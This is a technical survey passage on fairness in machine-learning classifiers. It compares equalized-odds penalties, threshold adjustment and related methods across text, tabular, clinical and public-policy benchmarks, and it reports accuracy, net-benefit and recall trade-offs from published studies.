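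They also object that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people it affects, can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and takes attention from remedies such as better data and access to care. They propose minimum rates instead, so that every group must reach, for example, a chosen TPR, and no group's performance has to be lowered.

In the earlier example, where scores were less informative for group B, equalized odds brought A down to B's rates. Requiring a minimum TPR of 0.84, which A already reaches under the most accurate rule, would instead leave A's threshold unchanged and lower B's. Accuracy would be 75.6%, compared with 69.1% under equalized odds. But B's FPR would rise from 0.31 to 0.50, so the FPR gap would more than double. Whether that is better for B depends on how harmful a false positive is.

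A developer could also prevent harm to any group by rejecting every model that has a lower TPR or a higher FPR in any group than the unconstrained model does on held-out data. In this example, only the unconstrained model's rule would pass, because both groups already do as well as their scores allow. The test is more useful for large networks like those Zietlow and colleagues studied, where it would have ruled out methods that made both groups worse off.

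### Classifying text

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, penalised differences between groups in cross-entropy loss. One version compares each group's loss with the average for the same label, and the other compares it with the average over all labels. They apply equal opportunity to every label, which with two labels amounts to equalized odds. They used the tweets and biographies from the previous section and the same measure of the gap, and trained only a small network on top of a frozen language model. Like last-layer retraining, this makes the penalty less likely to fall to zero during training.

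| | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| Reweighting | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 8.6 |
| Adversary | 74.5 | 30.6 | 79.7 | 16.8 |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 10.8 |
| Penalty within each label | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 |
| Penalty across labels | 75.2 | 11.5 | 81.7 | 12.7 |

On tweets, the penalties left the smallest gaps and raised accuracy. Accuracy rose because the base rates differed between training and test. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English, whereas the test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of dialect and label. Dialect therefore helped to predict the label in training, but relying on it caused errors in the test. The within-label penalty raised test accuracy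 by three points, but on tweets with the training mix it would lower accuracy by about six points, from about 84% to about 78%. This estimate assumes that each combination keeps its test accuracy and that the gaps are similar for both labels.

On the biographies, whose test set kept its natural proportions, the penalties lowered accuracy by less than one point but closed only about a quarter of the gap. FairBatch did better on both measures. The adversary did not improve fairness, although Shen and colleagues note that later work got better results from it with more tuning.

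They also tested the two parts of the penalty separately. For each label, the penalty adds λ to the training weight of the group with the higher loss and subtracts λ from the weight of the other group. When they only added weight for the worse-served group, the gap on the biographies fell to 9.0 points and accuracy fell to 80.0%. When they only subtracted weight from the better-served group, the gap widened to 19.2 points and accuracy fell to 76.7%. With 28 occupations, each combination of occupation and gender is a small share of the data. The penalty is more prone to levelling down when a label is rare, because if λ exceeds that share, the better-served group's weight becomes negative and training makes its predictions worse.

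A single run of such an experiment is weak evidence, because the equalized-odds gap can change substantially with the random seed. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 language models to detect toxic comments, without a fairness term, and measured the gap between comments that mention religion and those that don't. For one model, changing only the seed moved the gap between 0.11 and 0.30, while balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Correcting another model's scores, which took minutes and no retraining, cut its gap from 0.18 to 0.08.

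The largest of those models had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and developers now often classify text by prompting a general-purpose model. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists fairness terms in the training loss among the available remedies, but recent experiments have also tested other methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found fine-tuning significantly fairer than prompting in 72% of comparisons. Pre-processing the training data improved the results further. None of these methods changes the loss, so the experiments don't test an equalized-odds penalty. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* proposes post-processing for closed models, whose weights and training code are unavailable.

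## Benchmark comparisons on public tabular datasets

Models for tabular data, such as census, credit or court records, usually make some mistakes on their training data, so in-processing methods have errors to equalize across groups. In large image networks, an equalized-odds penalty often stops working because the network makes no such mistakes. The main alternative to in-processing is threshold adjustment, which takes seconds and requires no retraining.

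### How to read a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots accuracy, or another performance measure, against the equalized-odds gap. Each trained model is one point. A model dominates another if it performs at least as well, has a gap at least as small, and is better on at least one of the two. The curve joins the models that no other model dominates.

Suppose one method reaches 82% accuracy with an equalized-odds gap of 0.08, and another reaches 80% with a gap of 0.02. Neither method is better on both measures. Both results could lie on the same trade-off curve between accuracy and the gap, in which case either method would produce the other's result at a different setting.

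Comparisons with threshold adjustment often have this problem, because developers usually use it to close the gap completely, while penalties and constraints tend to leave some of it. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a training method that closed only half of the gap would look 0.9 points more accurate than threshold adjustment without being any more efficient.

Data preparation can also distort a comparison. In *FFB*, a benchmark of in-processing methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) list five papers whose reported accuracy on Adult ranges from about 68% to 85%. They attribute the spread to differences in how researchers cleaned and split the data. This 17-point spread is many times larger than most of the accuracy losses these papers are meant to measure.

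Comparing methods at the same gap takes a lot of computing because nobody knows in advance what gap a given penalty weight will leave. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of ten methods on six tabular datasets, notes that getting results at every fairness level requires trying many fairness strengths.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to compare threshold adjustment with methods that act before or during training. Five of their six datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey and cover 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. The tasks are to predict a person's income, commuting time, public health coverage, change of address and employment. The sixth, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), has 49,075 records, and the task is to predict who will use medical services at least ten times in a year. All six datasets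 are grouped by race, with four groups in the census data and three in MEPS.

The study used four kinds of model: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Where the software allowed it, each was combined with five fairness methods: two pre-processing methods, exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM. Including the four models without any fairness method, there were 20 combinations. Each was trained with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models per dataset. Repeating the five census tasks with only Black and white people added another 5,000 models.

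To compare methods at the same permitted gap between groups' error rates, Cruz and Hardt wrote threshold adjustment as a linear program that allows a gap of up to r. For each group, the program selects a point (FPR, TPR) on or below the group's ROC curve. It minimises total error while ensuring that no two groups' TPRs or FPRs differ by more than r. Setting r = 0 gives exact equalized odds, which often requires random decisions. In their illustration, r = 0.05 was enough to make randomness unnecessary. The program usually takes a few seconds to solve.

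Benchmark comparisons need to separate the effect of a fairness method from the quality of the underlying model. If boosted trees trained with a constraint beat a threshold-adjusted logistic regression, the reason may be that boosted trees predict better. Unprocessing addresses this by recovering the unconstrained classifier from any model's scores.

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Take each model's scores and choose a separate threshold for each group that maximises accuracy on the validation data, with no limit on the gap. This step is the unprocessing.
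3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness.
4. Adjust that one model's thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01, from zero up to the gap it has when unprocessed.
5. Plot the resulting curve on the test data together with all 1,000 original models.

Step 2 can detect whether a fair model lost accuracy only through its thresholds. In the example with normal scores, unprocessing the best rule with equalized odds would replace its shared threshold with a separate one for each group and raise accuracy from 85.2% back to 86.5%, the unconstrained optimum, so the shared threshold caused the entire loss. If fair training had made the model ignore a useful feature, no choice of thresholds could restore the full 86.5%.

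Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained without a constraint, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group. If a person's calibrated score is s, a positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − s and a negative prediction with probability s. If both errors count equally, the best threshold is therefore 0.5 in every group, whatever its base rate.

### Results for the 11,000 models

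On every dataset, adjusting the thresholds of the selected model matched or beat all the other models at every size of equalized odds gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison slightly favoured the competing models, because Cruz and Hardt chose their one model on validation data, whereas a competing model could reach the frontier through luck on the test data.

Among the in-processing methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best, and neither consistently beat the other. After unprocessing on the income data, their models had about the same accuracy and gap as models trained without a constraint. Their scores evidently contained similar information, so the constraint had mainly changed the decision thresholds. The constrained models varied widely in how much of the gap they closed, while threshold adjustment gave finer control over its size.

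The selected model always used boosted trees but was not always unconstrained. For commuting time and employment, it came from a pre-processing method that removes the features' correlation with the group, and for change of address it came from grid search. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes produce more accurate scores because they use more computing. They recommend starting from the best unconstrained model, but they tested the slightly broader approach of starting from the most accurate scores, whichever method produced them.

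Exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. FairGBM added relatively little time, and threshold adjustment added little more than the time needed to compute the scores. The whole study used 20,526 processor hours.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the number of groups. On the income data, the most accurate classifier had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. Before any fairness method was applied, the two-group gap was below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 for change of address and employment. Some increase follows from the definition, because the gap compares the highest and lowest rates, and adding a group for a given classifier can widen this range but not narrow it. Many papers test only two groups, so they may underestimate both the gap and the accuracy lost in closing it.

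### Where the result may not hold

Hardt and colleagues proved that threshold adjustment is optimal when the scores equal the true probabilities. Boosted trees trained on a million records probably produce scores close to those probabilities. Restricted models and models trained on small datasets may not, and Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples show how much accuracy threshold adjustment can lose in that case. The MEPS results agree with those from the other datasets, but their confidence intervals are wide, and Cruz and Hardt warn that scores on smaller datasets may be further from optimal. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

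For in-processing, the study included only FairGBM and two versions of the reductions method. It therefore does not directly compare threshold adjustment with adversarial training or with a penalty on a neural network's scores.

The five census experiments also split one year's data at random, so base rates were the same in training and testing. A change in base rates alone would not affect the equalized-odds gaps of either the constrained or the threshold-adjusted models, but it could change which of them is more accurate.

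The most important practical condition is that threshold adjustment needs to know each person's group when it makes a decision.

### Deciding without knowing the group

Han, Chi and colleagues give this as one reason for studying in-processing, which needs group labels only in training. The difference can matter legally. In the United States, a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, prohibits using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

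Post-processing doesn't always need a person's group at prediction time either. *FRAPPE* (2023) noted that then-existing post-processing methods all applied a separate transformation to each group. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes a method that avoids this for equalized odds. The developer trains another model to predict a person's group and true label jointly from the features, and uses its predictions to set the decision threshold. Like in-processing, this still requires group labels in the training data, and its results depend on how well that model predicts.

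There is also some doubt about whether in-processing avoids using the group, because in theory the most accurate fair classifier infers it from the other features. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks trained on CelebA do this. They used every ordered pair of nine attributes, such as smiling and young, as the label and the group, for a total of 72 tasks. For each task they trained networks with 12 different weights on a demographic-parity penalty, froze each network, and trained a linear classifier to predict the group from its last layer.

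A heavier fairness penalty made the group easier to predict in 71 of the 72 tasks, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the label was attractiveness and the group was gender, the penalty made the network represent gender more clearly, and the accuracy of predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that uses the group openly. One output, f, predicts the label and another, g, predicts the group. The network accepts a person if

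f + a₁ × g + a₂ > 0,

where a₁ and a₂ are constants chosen on validation data. If g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the threshold on f is −a₂ for the first group and −a₁ − a₂ for the second. This is threshold adjustment with an inferred group. Because both outputs are linear functions of the last layer, they can be merged into one, and the finished network looks like any other.

On the attractiveness task, for a given difference in acceptance rates, the network with two outputs was about as accurate as both a network trained with the penalty and explicit thresholds that used the recorded gender. The penalty could not bring the difference much below 0.1, while the other two methods could. On some tasks, the penalised networks made nearly the same decisions as the network with two outputs. Lohaus and colleagues identified people whom a penalised network rejected but would have accepted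 if their apparent gender had been different. They argue that such networks treat people differently by group and are likely to be unlawful in many situations under US law.

The finding may not carry over to equalized odds on tabular data. A model can infer gender almost perfectly from photographs, but it may not be able to infer race well from financial records. Inferring the group is also less useful in some cases for satisfying equalized odds than for satisfying demographic parity. In the example with normal scores, equalized odds required one threshold for everybody, whereas demographic parity would have required separate ones. Lohaus and colleagues also don't expect their result to apply to methods that try to remove information about the group from a network's internal representation, including adversarial methods.

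In-processing has an administrative advantage because nobody has to record the group of each new applicant. The claim that its decisions do not depend on the group is less well supported, and a developer who relies on it should test the trained network as Lohaus and colleagues did.

### Datasets without a stable gap

For *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, most of them with two alternative groupings. On tabular data they used a network with two layers of 256 units. Before testing any fairness method, they trained unconstrained networks on ten random splits to see whether each dataset showed a gap between groups. The table gives a selection of the results in percentage points. It also includes the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, calculated from the reported label counts.

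| Dataset (group) | Accuracy | Always choosing the common label | Equalized-odds gap (± standard deviation) | Verdict in *FFB* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 85.4 | 75.2 | 14.2 ± 3.1 | Biased |
| COMPAS (race) | 67.1 | 54.6 | 29.0 ± 6.7 | Biased |
| ACSIncome (race) | 82.4 | 58.8 | 9.7 ± 0.7 | Biased |
| ACSTravelTime (race) | 66.5 | 51.5 | 15.2 ± 1.2 | Biased |
| German credit (sex) | 75.4 | 70.0 | 14.5 ± 11.6 | Biased but unstable |
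| Bank marketing (age) | 91.2 | 88.5 | 10.7 ± 5.7 | Biased but unstable |
| KDD Census (race) | 94.5 | 93.7 | 6.6 ± 5.8 | Too little bias |
| ACSPublicCoverage (race) | 71.7 | 63.3 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | Too little bias |
| ACSMobility (race) | 77.0 | 76.5 | 0.8 ± 1.1 | Too little bias |
| ACSEmployment (race) | 82.0 | 54.3 | 3.5 ± 0.8 | Too little bias |
| ACSEmployment (sex) | 81.6 | 54.3 | 10.8 ± 0.2 | Too little bias |

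The gap in this table appears to be the TPR difference plus the FPR difference, so it can be up to twice the usual equalized-odds gap. On Adult, the TPR difference was 7.9 points, which leaves about 6.2 points for the FPR difference.

On German credit, the standard deviation is almost as large as the gap. With 1,000 records, a fairness method can appear to work or fail because of the particular data split. Cruz and Hardt excluded this dataset partly for its size and partly because encoding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex. They also excluded COMPAS because of measurement bias and leakage of the outcome into the features.

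The network has almost no gap between groups on ACSMobility because it is barely more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same label. A fairness method tested on this task therefore has almost no gap to correct and almost no accuracy to lose.

The verdict on ACSEmployment by sex seems wrong for equalized odds, because the equalized-odds gap of 10.8 points is among the most stable in the benchmark. The verdicts seem to follow acceptance rates, which differ by only 0.6 points between men and women. A dataset can be useless for studying demographic parity and still suitable for studying equalized odds.

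### What FFB found about the methods

The benchmark's best-known result is that a penalty based on HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence between scores and group, gave the best balance of performance and fairness on tabular data. But the main comparison measured fairness by acceptance rates and the groups' whole score distributions, ignoring the true label, so a method that does well on it can do badly on equalized odds. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on ACSIncome, the HSIC penalty narrowed the TPR gap between racial groups from 7.4 to 2.8 points but widened the gap between the sexes from 2.1 to 5.0.

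For equalized odds, Han, Chi and colleagues compared an unconstrained network with networks trained with a penalty on either the soft TPR gap alone or both the soft TPR and FPR gaps, using 14 penalty weights from 0.2 to 4. The results showed the usual trade-off between AUROC and the gap. The published curves pool the datasets and report results relative to the unconstrained network, so they do not show how much performance was lost on any one dataset.

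Adversarial training was the least reliable method. It showed no consistent trade-off, and changing its strength did not reliably change fairness, whereas a larger weight generally increased fairness with the other methods. On tabular and image data, the fairness measures varied much more than accuracy during training. Han, Chi and colleagues got more stable results by lowering the learning rate in steps and stopping only once it was very small.

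### Private synthetic data

The ranking of methods could change with lower-quality training data. In their benchmark *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on artificial records generated under differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any individual's record can influence the result. Such records are safer to share than the originals, but the noise can distort the patterns for small groups.

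The study generated private versions of Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome for Utah and a fully simulated dataset, at 12 levels of privacy, and tested every model on real data. The in-processing methods were exponentiated gradient and grid search. The main post-processing methods were an equalized-odds correction of the labels and reject-option classification, which changes decisions only for people near the threshold. The study repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and three kinds of model.

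Averaged over all methods, a fairness intervention reduced the TPR gap by 12 points compared with the same model trained on private data without one. To compare the stages of intervention, Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each model by its distance from perfect accuracy and perfect fairness,

√(0.5 × (1 − performance)² + 0.5 × gap²),

where performance is accuracy or the F1 score, and the gap is the difference in TPRs or in acceptance rates. The better of the two post-processing methods had a lower score than the better in-processing method in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons. It beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8%.

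The formula reflects a choice about how much accuracy to trade for a smaller gap. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.158, and one with 78% accuracy and a gap of 0.02 scores 0.156. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to the unadjusted model's but reduced the gap less, so a user who cared more about accuracy might rank it higher.

Post-processing also had an extra set of real records for tuning its corrections. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the comparison using private records for this tuning instead, and their conclusions held. They then tried 25 settings for each in-processing method, with little effect. However, they kept the permitted violation fixed in those trials, and that setting most directly controls how much of the gap remains. Part of post-processing's advantage may therefore come from comparing the methods at different gaps, one of the errors Cruz and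 Hardt set out to correct.

The benchmark did not measure differences in false positive rates separately, so it does not show which stage comes closest to full equalized odds. Its results do suggest that threshold adjustment can work well even when the training data are not clean.

### The case for changing what the model learns

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) argue in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that post-processing often loses more accuracy than in-processing for the same gain in fairness. They still value it because a developer can change the permitted fairness gap after deployment without retraining a large model, for example when a regulator tightens its guidelines.

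Sakata and Fukuchi's method combines in-processing and post-processing. It trains a network to draw people's features towards the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, which makes later threshold adjustment more efficient. On real datasets it consistently did better than ordinary post-processing and about as well as in-processing, and required only one training run. An alternative is to train a single network that takes the penalty weight as an input, but they cite evidence that such a network must be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to perform as well.

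Their experiments concern demographic parity, so they don't directly contradict Cruz and Hardt. Both results could also hold for equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt adjusted the most accurate of 1,000 models, whose scores were probably close to the true probabilities and left little room for improvement. With a weaker starting model, better features could well reduce the accuracy lost in adjusting the thresholds.

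### Accuracy lost for each reduction in the gap

Cruz and Hardt present their trade-offs as curves, so the table below uses figures from other experiments on the same public datasets. The second-to-last column shows the accuracy lost divided by the reduction in the gap. Boubekraoui and colleagues used exponentiated gradient, and Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell used an adversary. Liu and colleagues used the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, and their gaps cover only the TPR. All figures except the base rates are in percentage points.

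| Dataset (group) | Experiment | Gap, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy lost per 10 points of gap closed | Group base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | Boubekraoui and colleagues | 14.0, 4.2 | 83.6, 82.2 | 1.4 | 11% and 30% |
| Adult (sex) | Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell | 8.2, 1.1 | 86.0, 84.5 | 2.1 | 11% and 30% |
| Adult (sex) | Liu and colleagues | 8.4, 2.3 | 85.6, 83.3 | 3.8 | 11% and 30% |
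| Adult (race) | Liu and colleagues | 9.3, 0.4 | 84.4, 83.5 | 1.0 | Not reported |
| COMPAS (race) | Boubekraoui and colleagues | 10.2, 3.2 | 67.5, 66.7 | 1.1 | About 9 points apart |
| COMPAS (race) | Liu and colleagues | 19.4, 1.5 | 67.0, 65.6 | 0.8 | About 9 points apart |
| COMPAS (sex) | Liu and colleagues | 11.4, 0.4 | 66.9, 64.3 | 2.4 | Not reported |
| ACSIncome (race) | Liu and colleagues | 7.4, 1.3 | 81.2, 80.8 | 0.7 | Not reported |
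| ACSIncome (sex) | Liu and colleagues | 2.1, 0.9 | 82.0, 81.9 | 1.5 | Not reported |

(The COMPAS difference compares white defendants with everybody else, and the experiments may have grouped people differently.)

Narrowing the gap by ten points lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 3.8 points. Both groups' base rates are known only for Adult by sex and COMPAS by race. The base rates differ more in Adult, and all three accuracy losses there were larger than both losses for COMPAS. Theory would predict larger losses where base rates differ more, but two pairs of groups are far too few to establish this.

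The three results for Adult by sex differ more than the average results for the datasets do, even though the base rates are the same in all three. Part of the reason is that Zhang and her co-authors closed more of their gap than Boubekraoui and colleagues did, and closing the last part of a gap usually loses the most accuracy. Liu and colleagues' penalty also lost some accuracy by making acceptance rates more equal, which may also explain why their loss was higher for sex than for race on all three datasets.

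Chance also accounts for some of the variation. For ACSIncome by sex, the unconstrained TPR gap of 2.1 points had a standard deviation of 3.6 across ten runs, so the ratio in that row means very little.

In the theoretical example with normal scores where only the base rates differed, at 0.5 and 0.2, closing ten points of the gap lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points on average. In the second example, where the base rates were equal but the score was less informative about one group, it lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The measured losses fall between these values, so group differences in how well the features predict the outcome could matter more on these datasets than differences in base rates, although imperfect training would also raise the losses. Researchers could separate these causes more easily if they published each group's base rate and ROC curve along with the trade-off curve.

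## Costs measured in clinical and public-policy applications

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but in most real decisions some mistakes are worse than others. Missing a heart attack is worse than prescribing an unnecessary drug, and a county that can help only 500 people needs a model that picks the right 500, even if it ranks everyone else poorly. Researchers who tested fairness methods on such decisions found effects ranging from almost no loss of predictive performance to worse predictions for every group.

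### Predicting deaths, long stays and readmissions

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks on the records of 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million people in an American insurance database and 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston. The networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. There were 25 combinations of database, outcome and group attribute (age, sex or race, where recorded). Pfohl et al. tried ten penalty weights, from 0.001 to 10, for each combination. The equalized-odds penalties compared each group's scores with those of all patients, separately for patients with and without the outcome.

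With few exceptions, a larger weight lowered AUROC in every group. It also generally worsened calibration within groups, which had been good in the unconstrained models.

In the Stanford readmission data, the unconstrained model's AUROC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for Black patients. The groups' readmission rates were all between 4.4% and 5.8%, so the groups differed mainly in how well their records predicted readmission. Enforcing equalized odds across the whole score distribution gives every group the same AUROC. Unless training improved predictions for Black patients, it could do this only by making predictions worse for the other groups.

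Base rates differed much more for deaths by age. In hospital, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. In this comparison, the penalties greatly affected calibration between groups, so the same score corresponded to a different risk at different ages. Theory predicts this conflict between equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that their penalties may exaggerate the loss compared with a method that imposes the limit as a constraint. The little other early clinical evidence was also unfavourable to in-processing. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, found 12 studies, of which two tried in-processing. It failed to reduce bias in both, and other methods did better. In one of these two studies, on postpartum depression, reweighing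 the training data cut the TPR gap from 19 points to 2. In a June 2026 review, *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Ahmed concludes that adversarial training and similar methods remain largely untested in surgery.

### Net benefit

AUROC doesn't show whether patients end up with better treatment. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, therefore argue for judging clinical models by net benefit:

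net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR × t / (1 − t),

where p is the base rate and t is the risk at which the benefits and harms of treatment balance. If doctors treat at a risk of 20% or more, t / (1 − t) is 0.25, so four unnecessary treatments cancel the value of one necessary treatment.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, with base rates of 20% and 10%. As in the earlier theoretical example, the scores are normally distributed and equally informative in both groups. The table compares treating everyone whose risk is at least 20% with the best rule that satisfies equalized odds.

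| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR, same risk threshold | 0.84 and 0.16 | 0.72 and 0.08 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 136.5 | 54.4 |
| TPR and FPR, equalized odds | 0.80 and 0.12 | 0.80 and 0.12 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 135.1 | 52.5 |

Equalized odds slightly lowers net benefit in both groups. In the group with the lower base rate, it finds seven more sick patients but leads to treatment for 36 more healthy ones, which is a net loss if finding one sick patient justifies treating four healthy ones. In general, if a model is calibrated in every group and treatment has the same benefits and harms for everyone, a single risk threshold gives each group its highest net benefit, even though error rates differ between groups.

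Pfohl and colleagues tested this argument on the decision to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. They used insurance records of 5.8 million people to estimate each person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The incidence ranged from 8.3% among Asian patients to 13.6% among Black patients. About four-fifths of the patients dropped out of the data before ten years, so all the results depend on weights that correct for this. They took two treatment thresholds, 7.5% and 20%, from clinical guidelines, assumed that a statin lowers anyone's risk by 27.5%, and measured net benefit as the risk avoided minus the harm of treatment. For a given threshold, this is the formula above multiplied by a constant, so it ranks models the same way.

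Increasing the weight of a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty for equalized odds brought the groups' error rates closer together. AUROC fell modestly in every group, but net benefit fell clearly at the largest weights, where the penalty pushed the risk estimates towards the average incidence of about 11%. If every estimate were 11%, doctors would treat everybody at a threshold of 7.5% and nobody at 20%, and both policies would satisfy equalized odds without needing a model.

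Correcting the thresholds for this miscalibration recovered most of the lost net benefit, but error rates again differed between groups by about as much as in the unconstrained model, or more. A small penalty had appeared harmless or even slightly helpful because the unconstrained model overestimated risk and the penalty happened to correct that. Once both models had corrected thresholds, no penalty weight gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training did.

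Pfohl and colleagues state that the argument assumes that the records measure the outcome equally well in every group and that doctors are free to treat everyone above the threshold. A calibrated model can also be much less informative about one group, which then gains less from it.

In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) propose comparing net benefit between groups directly, partly because they are concerned about levelling down. Such comparisons need care when base rates differ, because even a perfect model's net benefit is only the base rate p, which is 200 per 1,000 patients in one group above and 100 in the other.

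### When only the top of the list receives help

Public agencies often cannot act on everyone whose score is above a threshold. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) covers four problems in which a fixed number of people, buildings or projects receive attention. Three came from work with governments, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site.

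| Problem | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Places | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for pupils, El Salvador | Dropping out of school | 25% | 10,000 | Over-age for their grade or not |
| Classroom crowdfunding, US | Missing the funding goal | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

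The performance measure was precision, the share of listed cases that turn out positive, and the fairness measure was the ratio of the groups' recall, or true positive rate (TPR). In each problem, the most precise models considerably favoured one group.

For in-processing, Lamba and colleagues used the constraint on false negatives that Zafar and colleagues introduced in 2017, allowing almost no difference between groups. It narrowed the gap only slightly in three problems and widened it appreciably in El Salvador. They attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The constraint applies at the model's decision boundary, a predicted probability of 0.5, whereas the ministry's cut-off is the score of the 10,000th-ranked pupil.

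Groups with equal true positive rates at the decision boundary can have very different rates at another cut-off. Suppose that positives in both groups have normally distributed scores centred on the boundary, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Half the positives in each group score above the boundary, so the constraint holds there. If the list only has room for people scoring at least one unit above the boundary, it includes 16% of A's positives and 2% of B's. If the cut-off is one unit below the boundary, it includes 84% of A's and 98% of B's, so the advantage shifts to B.

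The result is therefore evidence against using this constraint for this kind of decision, but Lamba and colleagues say it isn't a criticism of in-processing in general. A penalty that matches whole score distributions should in principle work at any cut-off, but they did not test one. They tried giving both groups the same base rate in the training data, which narrowed the gap in the crowdfunding problem, but none of their sampling schemes produced equal recall in Kansas or San Jose.

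Giving each group its own number of places worked much more consistently. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, describe the procedure for the same four problems. They take an earlier cohort whose outcomes are known and rank each group by score. For each person, they calculate the share of the group's positives who rank at least as high. They then fill the list in increasing order of that share until the places run out, which determines how many places each group gets. In the next cohort, the highest-scoring members of each group take those places.

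In Kansas, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the adjustment made it nearly equal. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Some of the tests covered few cohorts, so they don't prove that precision was unaffected, but any loss was too small to matter much in practice.

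Equalizing recall probably lowers precision so little because people just below the cut-off need help almost as often as those just above it. Suppose that it replaces 50 of the 500 people on the Kansas list, and that 45% of those removed and 40% of those added would return to jail. The list then contains 2.5 fewer correct cases, and precision falls by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when an agency has many more places or when the features predict the outcome much worse for one group. In Kansas, they found no loss of precision for any number of places they tried.

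This adjustment targets equal opportunity rather than equalized odds, and it is less robust to changing base rates than a fixed threshold. If a group has 1,000 positives and 100 places, half of which go to positives, its recall is 5%. If its positives double to 2,000 and it keeps its 100 places, recall will fall unless every place goes to a positive. A fixed threshold would keep recall at 5% under prevalence shift, but it would select more people than the budget allows. An agency using this method therefore has to recalculate each group's places as base rates change.

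### Chest X-rays and retinal scans

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on two large collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with groups defined by race, sex and age. The main task was to recognise X-rays that show no disease, so a false positive is a missed diagnosis.

An adversary and two penalties on score distributions brought the groups' error rates together, but only at large weights, where AUROC dropped substantially and calibration worsened for every group. No group did better at any weight than it had with simple balancing, which repeats images from smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Methods designed to help the worst-served group did not beat balancing either. Unlike the penalties that stopped having an effect in large image networks, the adversary and these two penalties still affected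 the gap in error rates on new images, possibly because Zhang and colleagues stopped training early.

Part of this loss may have been avoidable. In the ordinary model, Black patients had both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than white patients, while AUROC and calibration did not differ significantly. One would expect this pattern if the model is about equally informative for both groups but the shared threshold falls at different points on their ROC curves. Separate thresholds for each group might then close much of the gap with little loss of performance, but the study left post-processing methods such as this for later work.

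The labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, were also unreliable. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled as showing no disease, only 64% of the labels were right. They were least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst.

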